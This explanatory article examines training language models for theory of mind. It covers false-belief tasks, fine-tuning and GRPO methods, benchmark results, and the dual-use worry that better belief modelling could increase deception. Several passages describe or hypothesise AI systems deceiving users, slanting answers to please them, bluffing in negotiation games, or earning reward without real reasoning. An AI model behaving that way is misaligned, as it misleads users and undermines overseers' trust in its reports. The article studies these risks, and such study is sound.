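# Side effects and dual-use risks of training language models for theory of mind

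## What theory-of-mind training is and what could go wrong with it

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires, knowledge and intentions to others and to use them to predict or explain behaviour. Psychologists have studied it since the late 1970s, at first in chimpanzees and later mostly in young children. In the 2020s, AI researchers began studying it in large language models, which underlie chatbots such as ChatGPT and produce text by predicting one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Much of this research tests models' theory of mind. Newer research tries to improve it through mental-state training, in which researchers fine-tune a finished model (continue its training) on a narrow set of questions about what characters or users believe, want and intend.

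Developers hope theory-of-mind training will help models understand their users better. But fine-tuning a model on one task can make it worse at another, and knowing what a person believes makes it easier to change those beliefs, whether by honest argument or by lying. How serious either problem is depends partly on how the training works, so a single training example is a useful place to start.

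### The false-belief task

Most of the examples are based on the false-belief task, which tests the ability to predict what someone will think or do when their belief no longer matches the facts. The psychologists Simon Baron-Cohen, Alan Leslie and Uta Frith published the best-known version in 1985. Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves the room. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to a box. The test-taker has to say where Sally will look for the marble when she comes back.

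Sally will look in the basket, because she did not see the marble being moved. Anyone who answers "the box" has reported where the marble is and ignored what Sally knows. Three-year-olds mostly give that answer, and too reliably to be guessing. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Theory of Mind*, children all over the world go from consistently failing such questions to consistently passing them, usually before school age.

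Sally's belief about the marble is a first-order belief. Beliefs can also be nested. "Anne thinks that Sally thinks the marble is in the basket" describes a second-order belief, and the order of a belief is the depth of this nesting. The original story is a poor second-order test because the first-order and second-order answers are both "the basket". Lábadi and Beke (2017), in *Mental State Understanding in Children with Agenesis of the Corpus Callosum*, used a modified story in which the two answers differ. On her way out, Sally looks back through the keyhole and sees Anne move the marble, but Anne does not notice. Sally now knows where the marble is, and Anne has a false belief about what Sally knows.

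| Question | Order | Original story | Keyhole story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where is the marble? | zero | box | box |
| Where will Sally look? | first | basket | box |
| Where does Anne think Sally will look? | second | basket | basket |

Arslan, Taatgen and Verbrugge (2017) report in *Five-Year-Olds' Systematic Errors in Second-Order False Belief Tasks* that children begin to pass first-order tasks at around four and need another one to three years for second-order ones. They also point out that a child who wrongly answers "box" to the last question in the table may be naming either the marble's real location or the place where Sally actually believes it is. To tell these errors apart, they used a story in which a third person moves the object once more, so that the object's real location, the first-order answer and the second-order answer all differ. Of the wrong answers that 72 five- and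 six-year-olds gave, 65% were first-order answers and 29% named the object's real location.

Right answers can be ambiguous in the same way, which matters for training. *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reproduces an item in which Amelia moves a pair of jeans to a treasure chest while Hunter is in the room. Both leave, and Hunter returns. The question is where Amelia thinks Hunter will search for the jeans. The correct answer is the treasure chest, but that is also where the jeans are and where Hunter will search, so a model can answer correctly without modelling Amelia.

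### The stories researchers train on

Six collections of stories and questions recur in this work:

- ToMi (2019) has short stories, generated by a script, about objects that change place, with first- and second-order questions.
- Hi-ToM (2023) puts five characters through a longer object-finding game and goes up to fourth order, for example where Oliver thinks Chloe thinks Lily thinks Avery thinks a tangerine is.
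- FANToM (2023) uses conversations whose participants do not all have the same information, with questions such as whether a named person knows a given fact.
- ExploreToM (2024) uses a search algorithm to find sequences of events that trip up a target model, and a language model can then rewrite them as natural prose.
- OpenToM (2024) has longer narratives and includes questions about characters' attitudes as well as about where they think things are.
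- ToMATO (2025) has multiple-choice questions about beliefs, desires, emotions, intentions and knowledge, based on conversations between role-playing language models.

According to an audit in *From Shortcuts to Reasoning* (Zhong, Lai and colleagues, 2026), the first four contain shortcuts, surface patterns that let a model answer correctly without reasoning about anyone's mind.

Large models have handled the plain Sally and Anne story for some time. *A Survey of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (Nguyen, 2025) summarises early results in which OpenAI's GPT-4 was already comparable to adults on some standard tasks, though models still made mistakes when the stories were given small adversarial changes. The training experiments mostly use much smaller models with freely available weights. Lu and colleagues trained versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters (the adjustable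 numbers inside a model), and Oh, Sagimbayeva and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Perception to Action Rules through Reinforcement Learning for Theory-of-Mind Reasoning*, went up to 14 billion. These models are far weaker than the systems most people use in late 2026, so side effects may not carry over unchanged from one to the other.

### Supervised fine-tuning

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to reproduce given answers. Each training item has a story, a question and a target answer. For example, an item could pair the original Sally and Anne story with the question "Where will Sally look for her marble?" and the target answer "basket".

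A language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, so it already assigns some probability to "basket". Training adjusts the parameters to raise it. The loss, the quantity that training pushes down, is the negative log-probability of the answer:

$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here x is the story and question, y_t is the t-th token of the target answer, and π_θ is the probability that a model with parameters θ assigns to that token given everything before it. If "basket" is a single token and the model gives it a probability of 0.2, the loss is −ln 0.2, or about 1.61. If training raises the probability to 0.9, the loss falls to about 0.11.

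This formula doesn't take into account how the model arrives at the answer. Lu and colleagues trained on 3,200 items with only the answers as targets. Zhong and colleagues did the same because they considered good written reasoning about mental states expensive to collect. Oh and colleagues tried both bare answers and longer targets that put an if-then rule before the answer (for example, "if Noor believes the pitcher holds oat milk, she will use it for the latte"). On average, their models did worse with the longer targets.

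### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RL) also needs the correct answer, but only for scoring. The model writes several answers of its own to the same question, usually with reasoning first. A scoring rule grades each one, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. In the experiments of Lu and colleagues, an answer gained 1 point if its reasoning and conclusion were in the required format and lost 1 otherwise. It gained 2 more if the conclusion was also correct, and lost 2 otherwise. The scoring rule did not check the reasoning. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that under their similar reward, a model could get full marks for producing an uninformative rule if its final answer was right.

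To turn scores into changes in the model, all three groups used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a method that the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced for mathematics problems in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). GRPO compares each answer with the others in its group. The advantage of answer i is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

where r_i is its reward, G is the number of answers and std is the standard deviation. A positive advantage raises the probability of the tokens in that answer, and a negative one lowers it.

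Take four sampled answers to the Sally question: "basket", "box", "box", "box". Score a correct answer 1 and a wrong one 0. The mean reward is 0.25. The squared deviations are 0.5625 for the correct answer and 0.0625 for each wrong one, which add up to 0.75; dividing by four and taking the square root gives a standard deviation of about 0.433. So "basket" gets an advantage of 0.75/0.433, or about +1.73, and each "box" gets −0.25/0.433, or about −0.58. (Some software divides by three where this calculation divides by four, and the advantages are then +1.5 and −0.5. *OR Else* (2026) lists this convention among the things that affect the estimate.)

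The scale of the reward does not affect the advantages. Under the scoring of Lu and colleagues, the four rewards would be 3, −1, −1 and −1 if every answer were in the right format, and the advantages would be exactly the same. The advantages depend on how often the model succeeds. If all four answers are right, or all four wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question, a weakness that *RePO* (2025) describes. A rare success gets a large advantage, about 2.65 for one correct answer out of eight, the group size Oh and colleagues used. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats this extra weight on very easy and very hard questions as a bias of the method. A model that always passes the Sally and Anne test therefore learns nothing more from it, and RL has its effect on stories the model gets right only some of the time.

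### The penalty for moving away from the starting point

Training on a reward alone can move a model far from its starting point. GRPO limits this in two ways. It caps how much changing a token's probability can improve the training objective in a single update, and it uses a KL penalty to limit how far the model moves in total. The penalty is based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. It compares the model in training with a frozen reference model, typically a copy from before the RL began. Training then maximises, roughly, the reward term minus β times the divergence, where β is a number the developer chooses.

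*DeepSeekMath* estimates the divergence token by token as

$$\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta} - \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta} - 1$$

which is zero when the two models give the token the same probability and positive otherwise. If the reference model gave "basket" a probability of 0.2 and the trained model now gives it 0.8, the ratio is 0.25 and the estimate is about 0.64. With DeepSeek's β of 0.04 that costs about 0.025. With the β of 0.001 that Oh and colleagues chose, it costs less than a thousandth. Zhong and colleagues set β to 0 for their text-only models, because their experiments indicated that theory-of-mind reasoning did not need the penalty.

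That may well be true of theory-of-mind scores, but it leaves open what happens to the model's other abilities. The trainer computes the penalty on answers to the training questions, so even a larger β directly limits drift only on stories about marbles and tangerines, and limits drift on arithmetic or medical advice only indirectly. The SFT loss above has no such penalty. SFT also trains the model to produce text it might rarely have written itself, such as a one-word reply with no reasoning, whereas RL works with answers the model already produces some of the time.

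### Three possible side effects

The most familiar side effect is the loss of abilities. Forgetting occurs when fine-tuning a model on one thing makes it lose an ability it already had. In experiments by Lu and colleagues, for instance, SFT brought scores on school mathematics close to zero, while RL left them about the same. Negative transfer occurs when training on one task lowers performance on a related one.

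Mental-state training might also add a harmful capability, where capability means what a model can do when it tries. For example, a model that tracks a reader's beliefs more accurately might write a more convincing scam email for a user who asks for one.

Theory-of-mind training might also change the model's propensities, meaning what it tends to do without being asked. For example, when a customer asks whether a product is any good, the model might infer what the customer wants to hear and slant its answer to match.

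Training can change a model's performance on other tasks, its ability to deceive and its tendency to deceive, and evidence about one of these changes is weak evidence about the others. A mathematics test doesn't measure deception, so a model that keeps its full score may still have become better at lying. A model may also become much better at deceiving people without doing it more often, or it might mislead users more often after training but so clumsily that hardly anyone believes it.

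Capability and propensity are also measured differently. To measure capability, experimenters instruct the model to do its best at the harmful task. The result is a lower bound, since a better prompt might bring out more. To measure propensity, they leave the model free to behave well or badly and count how often it behaves badly. That count depends on the situations they choose and on whether the model can detect that it is being tested. Capability is the main concern when users have bad intentions, and propensity is the main concern when they don't.

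The categories overlap in places. A model learns to refuse harmful requests in earlier training, and further fine-tuning could weaken that habit, which would be both forgetting and a changed propensity. A change after mental-state training also doesn't show that the mental-state content caused it. Weeks of training on one-word answers about any subject might harm a model's mathematical ability just as much. To isolate the effect of the content, a researcher needs a matched control, a copy of the model trained for the same time on similar data without mental-state content.

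Theory-of-mind training can produce harmful capabilities because it is dual-use, meaning that the same features that make it useful can also serve harmful ends. Nguyen's survey lists both better simulations of human behaviour for social science and more targeted deception as products of improved theory of mind. Two groups that do this training, Zhong and colleagues and Oh and colleagues, warn that others could use such work for manipulation. Unlike forgetting, this risk doesn't require a technical failure. The model does what its developers trained it to do, but for someone with bad aims, so more accurate training would make the problem worse.

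### Three views of the training

Supporters of theory-of-mind training argue that models need a theory of mind to work well and safely with people, and that suitable training can give them one. Others warn that deception and manipulation rely on the same ability, so strengthening it for good purposes also makes it more useful for bad ones. Sceptics argue that current training mostly teaches models the patterns of the benchmarks. If so, higher scores are weak evidence of either benefit or harm.

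## The case for training: models that understand what users mean

Supporters of theory-of-mind training start from the fact that people leave out much of what they mean and count on the listener to fill it in. Someone who says "it's cold in here" to a person beside an open window probably wants it closed. *Neural Theory-of-Mind?* (2022) draws on theories of communication, going back to the philosopher Paul Grice, in which understanding people's words requires reasoning about their minds.

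Requests to a chatbot have the same gaps. The user may not state their purpose, already knows some of the background, and may be wrong about the rest. A helpful model has to infer all this or ask, but models often do neither. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) cites tests on the Ambig-SWE benchmark in which coding agents (language models that can edit files and run programs) rarely asked about vague instructions and confidently went ahead instead.

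### Street's argument

In *LLM Theory of Mind and Alignment* (2024), the Google researcher Winnie Street describes how theory of mind could help align language models with human values. A system can satisfy the objective its designer wrote down without producing the outcome the designer wanted, and Street points out that users run into the same problem when they explain themselves badly. A person who types "Help me file my tax return" might want to find an adviser, fill in the form themselves or learn how tax returns work. A model that can tell which of these the person wants will give a better and more personal answer, whereas the usual training on human ratings pools feedback from thousands of people.

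The same ability would let a model skip what the user already knows, explain things at the right level and respond kindly to someone in distress. Street extends the argument to groups. An assistant that helps several people write a document could suggest that one of them soften a comment the others will find harsh. She also expects the ability to improve models' moral judgement. If a user is angry that a friend didn't invite them to something, the model could consider whether the friend left them out on purpose before encouraging a grudge. A model that infers a malicious purpose behind a request could refuse it.

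Street concedes a risk for nearly every benefit. A model with access to email might wrongly infer from a complaint about a boss that the user wants to resign, and send a resignation letter. Accurate inferences carry risks too. A model that can infer what users believe could deceive them, or flatter their existing views in ways that harm their longer-term interests. Empathetic replies could lead people to depend on the system. An assistant that out-reasons the other side in a negotiation would give its users an advantage over people who don't have one. Street adds that beliefs and moods change quickly, so a model's adaptations to them can soon be outdated.

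This argument is based on what theory of mind does for humans, and Street ends each half of it by asking for experiments. It supports models having the ability, however they acquire it. It supports fine-tuning on false-belief stories only if the training makes a model's inferences about real users more accurate and the model turns those inferences into suitable actions. Street herself names the second condition.

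### A request that rests on a false belief

Suppose a user has written this Python function to print a shop's orders from oldest to newest:

```python
def print_report(orders):
    sorted(orders, key=lambda order: order.date)
    for order in orders:
        print(order)
```

The orders come out newest first, and the user asks the model to make the loop run backwards.

In Python, `sorted` returns a new list and leaves the original unchanged. The function never uses the new list, so the loop prints the orders in the order they arrived. The user thinks the `sorted` line has rearranged `orders`, so the loop is the natural place to look for the problem, just as the basket is where Sally would look for her marble.

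A model that takes the request literally changes the loop to run over `reversed(orders)`. The output looks right because the user's test file lists the newest orders first, but the report will be wrong the first time a file uses a different order.

A model that tracks the user's belief infers what the user must be thinking for the request to make sense. To give the user what they wanted, it departs from the literal request and puts the `sorted` call in the first line of the loop, where its result gets used. It also explains that `sorted` doesn't change the list it receives.

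A good programmer could find this bug without thinking about the user. Belief tracking matters most in the explanation. If the model corrected the code without explaining the mistake, the user would still believe that `sorted` rearranges a list in place, and would probably write the same bug again.

### Knowing a belief and acting on it

The main objection is that a model that can answer questions about people's beliefs may not use those answers when it acts. A model could correctly say that the user doesn't know how `sorted` works and still reverse the loop. *Position* (2024) calls the ability to predict other agents "literal" theory of mind and the ability to choose good actions in response "functional" theory of mind. It argues that most benchmarks are misleading because they test only the literal kind.

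In *SimpleToM*, Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) measured a version of this gap. They had language models write 3,600 two-sentence stories about everyday situations and kept the 1,147 that three human annotators all judged sound. In one story, a can of Pringles has mouldy chips in it, and Mary picks up the can in the supermarket and walks to the cashier. The three questions are whether Mary is aware of the mould, whether she will pay for the chips or report the mould, and, if she paid, whether that was reasonable. Each question has two possible answers, so guessing would get 50%.

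| Model | Awareness (%) | Behaviour (%) | Judgement (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6 | 49.5 | 15.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9 | 67.0 | 24.9 |
| GPT-5 | 98.5 | 64.4 | 40.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3 | 73.8 | 65.8 |
| o1-preview | 95.6 | 84.1 | 59.5 |

Scores far below 50% mean that a model is making a systematic mistake. It judges Mary as if she could see the mould, much as a three-year-old expects Sally to look in the box. Asking the model to reason step by step helps only somewhat. In another story, Emily carries a toolbox with a venomous snake hidden inside, and a neighbour sees her. GPT-4o reasoned at length about the danger and concluded that the neighbour would keep away and call animal control.

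A reminder helped much more. When Gu and colleagues put the awareness question and the model's own answer into the prompt, GPT-4o's behaviour score rose from 49.5% to 82.8% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 67.0% to 96.9%. On the judgement question, Claude reached 84.1% but GPT-4o only 42.2%. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists three possible explanations for such gaps. The model may lack the ability, have it but not use it spontaneously, or represent the belief internally without connecting it to its choice of action. The reminder's large effect suggests that failure to use the ability is a big part of the problem.

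It is probably not the whole problem. Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, tested Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, on the same stories. It scored 99.4% on awareness and 28.9% on behaviour. (Gu and colleagues had 88.1% and 38.5% for the same model, so the exact size of the gap depends on the set-up.) A reminder raised the behaviour score to 63.2%, and a few steps of training on a related question with its answer, just before each test, raised it to 69.7%. Putting the answered question into the prompt instead raised behaviour to 66.0% but lowered judgement from 26.2% to 14.0%, so helping a model use a belief in one way can evidently make it worse at using it in another.

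These figures will become outdated, since the newest model in the table, GPT-5, is from 2025, and *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) finds that models do much better on theory-of-mind tasks than they did two years earlier. The gap still matters for this training, because false-belief stories mostly train models on the kind of question on which these models already score well above 90%.

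### Adding a user model without training

If models often fail to use what they can infer, one remedy is to have the system write down what the user thinks before it acts. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025) took this approach in *ToM-SWE*, pairing a coding agent with a second agent whose only job was to model the user. After each session, the second agent recorded what the user had wanted and how they liked to work, and the coding agent could consult it in later sessions. They did no fine-tuning and used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, with instructions and a memory, as the second agent.

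The researchers tested the pair on 500 real software issues that they had deliberately made vague. GPT-5 played the user, and a fix counted if it passed the project's tests. When the coding agent also ran on Claude Sonnet 4, the pair solved 63.4% of the issues, compared with 51.9% for the coding agent alone. In a harder version, the simulated users had individual preferences, which the agent could learn from records of earlier sessions. Some users would also refuse to answer if the agent asked too many questions at once. The pair solved 59.7% of this version, and the coding agent alone solved 18.1% (the paper's introduction gives 57.4% and 13.5%).

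The summaries of what the user wanted seem to have been the useful part, since access to the old sessions doesn't explain the gain by itself. With every model tested, an agent that could search the sessions on its own did worse than the pair. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it also did worse than an agent with no records (14.4% against 18.7%).

The simulated users were also more often highly satisfied with failed attempts by the pair (21.5%) than with those by the lone agent (8.8%). This could be a warning sign, since Street worries about models that please users without helping them. Zhou and colleagues read 44 of these cases and concluded that the users valued the agent's careful investigation and clear communication, and had not mistaken failure for success.

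In a separate three-week trial, 17 professional developers used the system for their own work. They accepted 74% of its 174 suggestions unchanged and another 12% with changes. The suggestions included adding tests for a new function and keeping edits to a minimum. The developers mostly agreed with the system's guesses about them, but the trial had no comparison group, so it can't show that they got more done.

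*Mutual Theory of Mind in Human-AI Collaboration* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports a controlled experiment in which 68 participants prepared burgers in a cooperative video game with an agent that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. Each participant played with and without an extra module that inferred the player's intentions from their actions and messages. The module made no significant difference to the team's performance, but participants felt that the agent understood them better when it was on. This is a reason to be careful with studies that measure only how users feel.

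In *Beyond Words*, Jafari, Hua and colleagues (2025) used transcripts of people bargaining over food, water and firewood for a camping trip, with labels for each speaker's beliefs, desires and intentions. Before a Llama 3 model wrote the next line, the researchers adjusted its activations (the numbers a model computes as it processes text) to represent the labelled mental state more strongly. Three language models then judged whether this line or one from the unadjusted model was closer to what the human negotiator had said.

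Excluding ties, the adjusted lines won about 67% of the time for the 3-billion-parameter model and 63% for the 8-billion-parameter model, according to the paper's discussion of its results. The abstract reverses the two figures. The experiment suggests that a model writes more human-like lines when it has the right picture of a speaker's mind. But the correct mental states came from the labels, so the experiment doesn't test whether the model can form that picture for itself. No users took part, so it also doesn't show whether sounding more like a human negotiator would help one.

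### Training on mental states in conversation

Hwang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Infusing Theory of Mind into Socially Intelligent LLM Agents*, trained models to infer speakers' mental states and use those inferences when replying. They used conversations between two language models with private goals. In one scenario, two friends are camping in the cold with a single blanket, which one wants to share and the other wants to keep. Partway through a conversation, the model wrote two hypotheses about the speakers' mental states and two possible replies for each hypothesis. The researchers continued the conversation from each reply for up to four more turns and had another model score how well both speakers met their goals. They then fine-tuned the model on the hypotheses and replies with the best scores.

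They tested the resulting system, ToMA, on Sotopia, a set of 90 social scenarios that range from cooperation to open conflict. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini scored the conversations. With Llama-3.1-8B, the goal score (out of 10) was 6.11 for the original model, 6.67 when the model was prompted to write down mental states before replying, and 7.48 after training. The relationship score, which runs from −5 to 5, was 0.27, 1.20 and 2.37 in the same three conditions. Gains were smaller for Qwen2.5-7B, whose goal scores were 7.26, 7.30 and 7.67.

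As an approximate control, Hwang and colleagues also fine-tuned copies of the models on the replies alone. These copies reached goal scores of 6.88 with Llama and 7.43 with Qwen2.5-7B, so mental-state content seems to account for part of the improvement. However, the copies also trained on fewer examples and replied without writing anything down first, and the extra thinking involved in writing first could help by itself.

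In these tests, both speakers were copies of the same trained model. The researchers also paired trained models with ordinary ones on the harder scenarios. With three of the four partners, the trained Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.15 to 0.55 points higher on its own goal than the version that was only prompted, and with the fourth the two were level. So some, but not all, of the benefit remains when the partner has had no such training.

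No person took part as a conversation partner. Humans only checked the judge's reasoning, which they found valid 93% of the time. A high goal score also doesn't always mean that the agent helped its partner. Some scenarios involve persuading a reluctant partner or winning a conflict, where understanding the partner better helps whoever the agent is working for. The training did favour outcomes that suited both speakers, and the combined scores usually rose. But the smallest trained model's typical failures included ignoring the partner's preferences and putting itself first.

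### What false-belief training has delivered

Hwang and colleagues trained on live conversations with goals, which are very different from false-belief stories about marbles and baskets. In *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?*, Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested the more common kind of training. They trained GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B on ExploreToM stories with SFT, and another copy of Llama with the RL method of Lu and colleagues. Because an assistant takes part in a conversation rather than just reading about it, they rewrote the stories in the first person by replacing the main character's name with "I". For comparison, they prompted untrained models either to consider the user's perspective or to anticipate the user's needs.

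The training worked as intended on stories. RL raised Llama's score from 61% to 81% on first-person versions of the ToMi questions.

On tasks with a checkable result, however, no method significantly improved performance. In simulated conversations about mathematics, physics and moral questions, Llama's accuracy went from 71.4% to 69.6% after SFT and 70.8% after RL, while GPT-4o's went from 83.2% to 83.3% after SFT. The trained models didn't reliably get better at writing code or editing documents with a simulated user either. The argument about unstated goals should apply to these two tasks in particular, because a vague request for code leaves more to infer about the user than a mathematics question does.

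Results were slightly better for emotional support. Gong and colleagues used two sets of conversations and rated the replies on qualities such as empathy and safety. SFT raised GPT-4o's overall rating from 7.37 to 7.40 on the first set and from 7.36 to 7.47 on the second, but only the second change was significant. The trained versions of Llama scored higher on listening on the first set, but their overall ratings stayed flat there and fell slightly on the second. Their ethics ratings fell by 0.16 to 0.40 points on both sets. The study had no matched control, so the mental-state content may not have caused these drops. Prompting, which is much cheaper, generally did better than training. Either prompt raised GPT-4o's rating on the first set to 7.58.

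The researchers then recruited 100 people to talk to the models about a problem they could relate to, such as academic pressure or a crisis at work. In each of three rounds, participants ranked anonymous replies from the original model and its variants. The rankings did not differ significantly in either family of models. Among the five Llama versions, ranked from 1 (best) to 5 (worst), the original averaged 3.09, the SFT version 2.98 and the RL version 3.08. A study of this size could miss a small preference but should have detected a large one.

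The best evidence that false-belief training makes models more helpful is a gain of about a tenth of a point for one model on one set of simulated conversations. The larger gains in coding and dialogue came from systems that wrote down what a particular user or partner was thinking and then acted on it. False-belief stories may still be useful as one ingredient of such a system, and stronger models might benefit more from them. But Gong and colleagues asked real people only about emotional support, so we can't tell from their study whether a model trained on these stories would be more likely to explain `sorted` to the user who needs to know.

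## The case for caution: deception also depends on modelling beliefs

People who urge caution about theory-of-mind training argue that its helpful and deceptive uses can't easily be separated, because both start from an accurate picture of what someone believes. For example, a model that works out why a user misunderstands `sorted` can explain the mistake, but a dishonest contractor who bills by the hour could use the same insight to write a fix that the user will soon break again.

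### From "requires" to "increases"

The argument goes back to the psychologists Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner, who introduced the false-belief task in 1983. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) summarises their point that a deceiver's plan includes the other person's false belief as a step. If Anne wants to keep the marble, she might tell Sally that the dog took it. This plan makes sense only if Anne understands that Sally can believe something untrue.

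Applied to training, the argument runs as follows:

1. To deceive someone deliberately is to try to make them believe something false.
2. Nobody can aim at that without representing that another person's belief can differ from the facts.
3. Representing such beliefs is part of theory of mind.
4. So deliberate deception requires theory of mind.
5. Mental-state training improves a model's theory of mind.
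6. So mental-state training increases a model's ability to deceive.

The first four steps are hard to dispute, though they apply only to deliberate deception. A model that repeats a false rumour from its training data misleads people without representing anyone's beliefs. The gap is between steps 4 and 6, where "requires" becomes "increases". Even if deception requires modelling beliefs, a model that already does this well enough to deceive may not get better at deceiving with more training in it.

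Better theory of mind helps a deceiver more if a lack of it was holding the deceiver back. Suppose a lie succeeds only if the liar works out what the listener believes, invents a plausible story and sticks to it under questioning. If the three steps are independent and the last two each have a 60% chance of success, a liar who manages the first step 10% of the time succeeds in 3.6% of attempts. Raising that 10% to 80% raises the overall success rate to 28.8%. But for a liar who already manages the first step 95% of the time, improving to 99% raises the overall rate only from 34.2% to 35.6%.

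These numbers are invented, and real training might also help with the other steps. Sticking to a story, for example, involves remembering what the listener has already heard. So step 6 may well be true, but it needs its own evidence.

### What happened when psychologists trained children

The best-known evidence comes from an experiment by Xiao Pan Ding and colleagues, *Theory-of-Mind Training Causes Honest Young Children to Lie* (2015). Three-year-olds first played a game in which they hid a candy under one of two cups while the experimenter's eyes were closed. The experimenter then asked where the candy was and chose whichever cup the child pointed to, so the child could win only by lying. The researchers kept the 42 children who told the truth in all ten rounds, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Understanding Others’ Thoughts Enables Young Kids to Lie*.

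They randomly assigned these children to two groups, and each group had six sessions, one every other day. One group learned about mental states. In one task, children guessed what was in a pencil box, saw that it didn't contain pencils, and then had to say what someone who hadn't looked inside would think was in it. The other group did tasks about physical concepts.

Afterwards, the children played the game again. According to the psychologist Tania Lombrozo in South Carolina Public Radio's *Is Your 4-Year-Old A Liar?* (2015), the children with theory-of-mind training lied in about six of the ten rounds, and the others in fewer than two. The difference lasted for more than a month.

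This is better evidence than a correlation, because the second group was a matched control, which most experiments on language models lack. The children also applied what they had learned about pencil boxes to a game about candy. Nobody told them to lie, so the researchers were counting unprompted lies. However, the experiment doesn't separate capability from propensity, because a child who had always wanted to win and had only now learned how would behave the same as a child who had become more willing to lie. Lombrozo makes the related point that learning to deceive is different from learning when deception is appropriate, which probably takes far longer than six sessions.

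A second experiment tested older children, who already have a basic theory of mind. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Advanced theory of mind and children’s prosocial lie-telling in middle childhood*, studied 66 nine- and ten-year-olds who had not told a polite lie when they received a disappointing gift. Half spent four weekly sessions reading and discussing stories about misunderstandings, persuasion, double bluffs and jokes, while the control group discussed stories about physical events. Two weeks after the sessions ended, the first group was more likely than the control group to tell a polite lie about the gift, but the effect had gone six months later.

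So improving an existing ability can also increase lying, at least for a while. But these lessons were unusually closely related to lying, because the teachers asked what a character could do or say to change another character's mind. Typical false-belief questions about a moved object don't involve this. The lies were also meant to spare someone's feelings, so the result is weak evidence about lying for gain.

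### How strong the link is outside the laboratory

Children with better theory of mind tend to lie more, but theory of mind is not the main thing that determines how much they lie. *Lying and Theory of Mind* (Lee and Imuta, 2021) combined 81 studies of 7,826 children aged 2 to 14 and found a correlation of 0.23 between theory of mind and lying. Squaring it gives about 0.05, so differences in theory of mind account for roughly 5% of the variation in lying.

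Theory of mind was linked most strongly to maintaining a lie and least strongly to telling one spontaneously. This fits the idea that theory of mind affects the ability to deceive more than the inclination to, since keeping up a lie under questioning depends mostly on skill, while lying spontaneously also depends on inclination. The link was also stronger for first-order than for second-order theory of mind.

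Studies that follow children over time disagree about which part of theory of mind matters for lying. In *Earlier false belief understanding predicts later lie-telling behavior in preschool children*, Wang, Gao and Shao (2024) tested 104 children three times, four months apart. Children who understood false beliefs better at one test lied more at a later one, but early lying didn't predict later understanding of false beliefs.

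Zhao, Shang and colleagues (2021), in *A Longitudinal Study of the Relations Between Theory of Mind, Executive Function*, followed 97 children on a similar schedule and found no such effect of false-belief understanding. Lying grew faster in children who understood that people can want different things, or that people know only what they have had the chance to find out, and in children who were better at controlling their impulses. The children in this study were about eight months younger at the start, which may partly explain the different results.

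Knowing how a lie will affect someone can also be a reason not to tell it, and some results suggest that people with better theory of mind are less inclined to deceive. *Interpretive Diversity Understanding, Parental Practices, and Contextual Factors* cites a study in which preschoolers with higher theory-of-mind scores were less likely to cheat in a guessing game. *Theory of Mind and Concealing vs. Forthcoming Communication in Adolescence* describes research in which young adolescents with better theory of mind tended to tell only occasional lies, mostly kind ones.

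### Why a language model is not like a three-year-old

Ding and colleagues chose children who had never lied in the game, so there was a lot of room for their lying to increase. Language models are much closer to the liar in the invented example above who starts at 95%. The larger models that Gu and colleagues tested could nearly always identify whether a character was aware of a hidden fact, an ability much like the understanding of who knows what that predicted lying in the study by Zhao and colleagues. Models have also been trained on many stories about liars and swindlers, and in some experiments they deceive people without any mental-state training.

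It is also unclear whether models transfer what they learn as the children did. Gong and colleagues found that models trained on false-belief stories got better at such stories without becoming reliably more helpful. If the training doesn't carry over to helping people, it may not carry over to deceiving them either. But this inference is shaky, because deceiving someone depends directly on tracking what they know, whereas helping someone with a physics question depends mainly on knowing physics.

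The comparison with children is more apt in one respect, because models often fail to use what they can report about other people's beliefs. Training that closed this gap would give a model an ability it lacked, and the effect on deception could be much larger than a small benchmark gain would suggest. Cautious developers should therefore worry most about this kind of training, which is also the kind supporters most want.

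### Agents that model each other

Researchers can set how deeply a simulated agent models others and watch what changes. Alon's *Theory of Mind in Partially Observed, Mixed-Motive Games* summarises doctoral research of this kind. In these mixed-motive games, the players' interests partly conflict, and each player has information that the other can't see.

The agents use a framework called the interactive partially observable Markov decision process (IPOMDP). Each agent assigns probabilities to the facts it can't observe and to what the other agent believes and wants. It updates these probabilities after every move, then chooses the action with the highest expected reward. The models can be nested, so a buyer can reason about a seller who is reasoning about the buyer.

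In one game, a seller tries to infer a buyer's preferences from the buyer's behaviour. A buyer with enough theory of mind predicts this inference and feigns interest in the item it likes less. The buyer bluffs because it is pursuing a goal while modelling what the seller will conclude, not because anyone programmed it with a rule for bluffing.

A seller that models such a buyer stops trusting what it sees. Alon measures this with the KL divergence between the seller's beliefs before and after watching the buyer. Suppose a seller initially thinks a buyer is equally likely to prefer a red or a blue vase, and the buyer lingers over the blue one. A trusting seller might become 90% confident in blue, a divergence of about 0.37, while a sceptical seller might move only to 55%, a divergence of about 0.005. The scepticism protects the seller from bluffs, but it also prevents an honest buyer from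 communicating a preference by acting on it.

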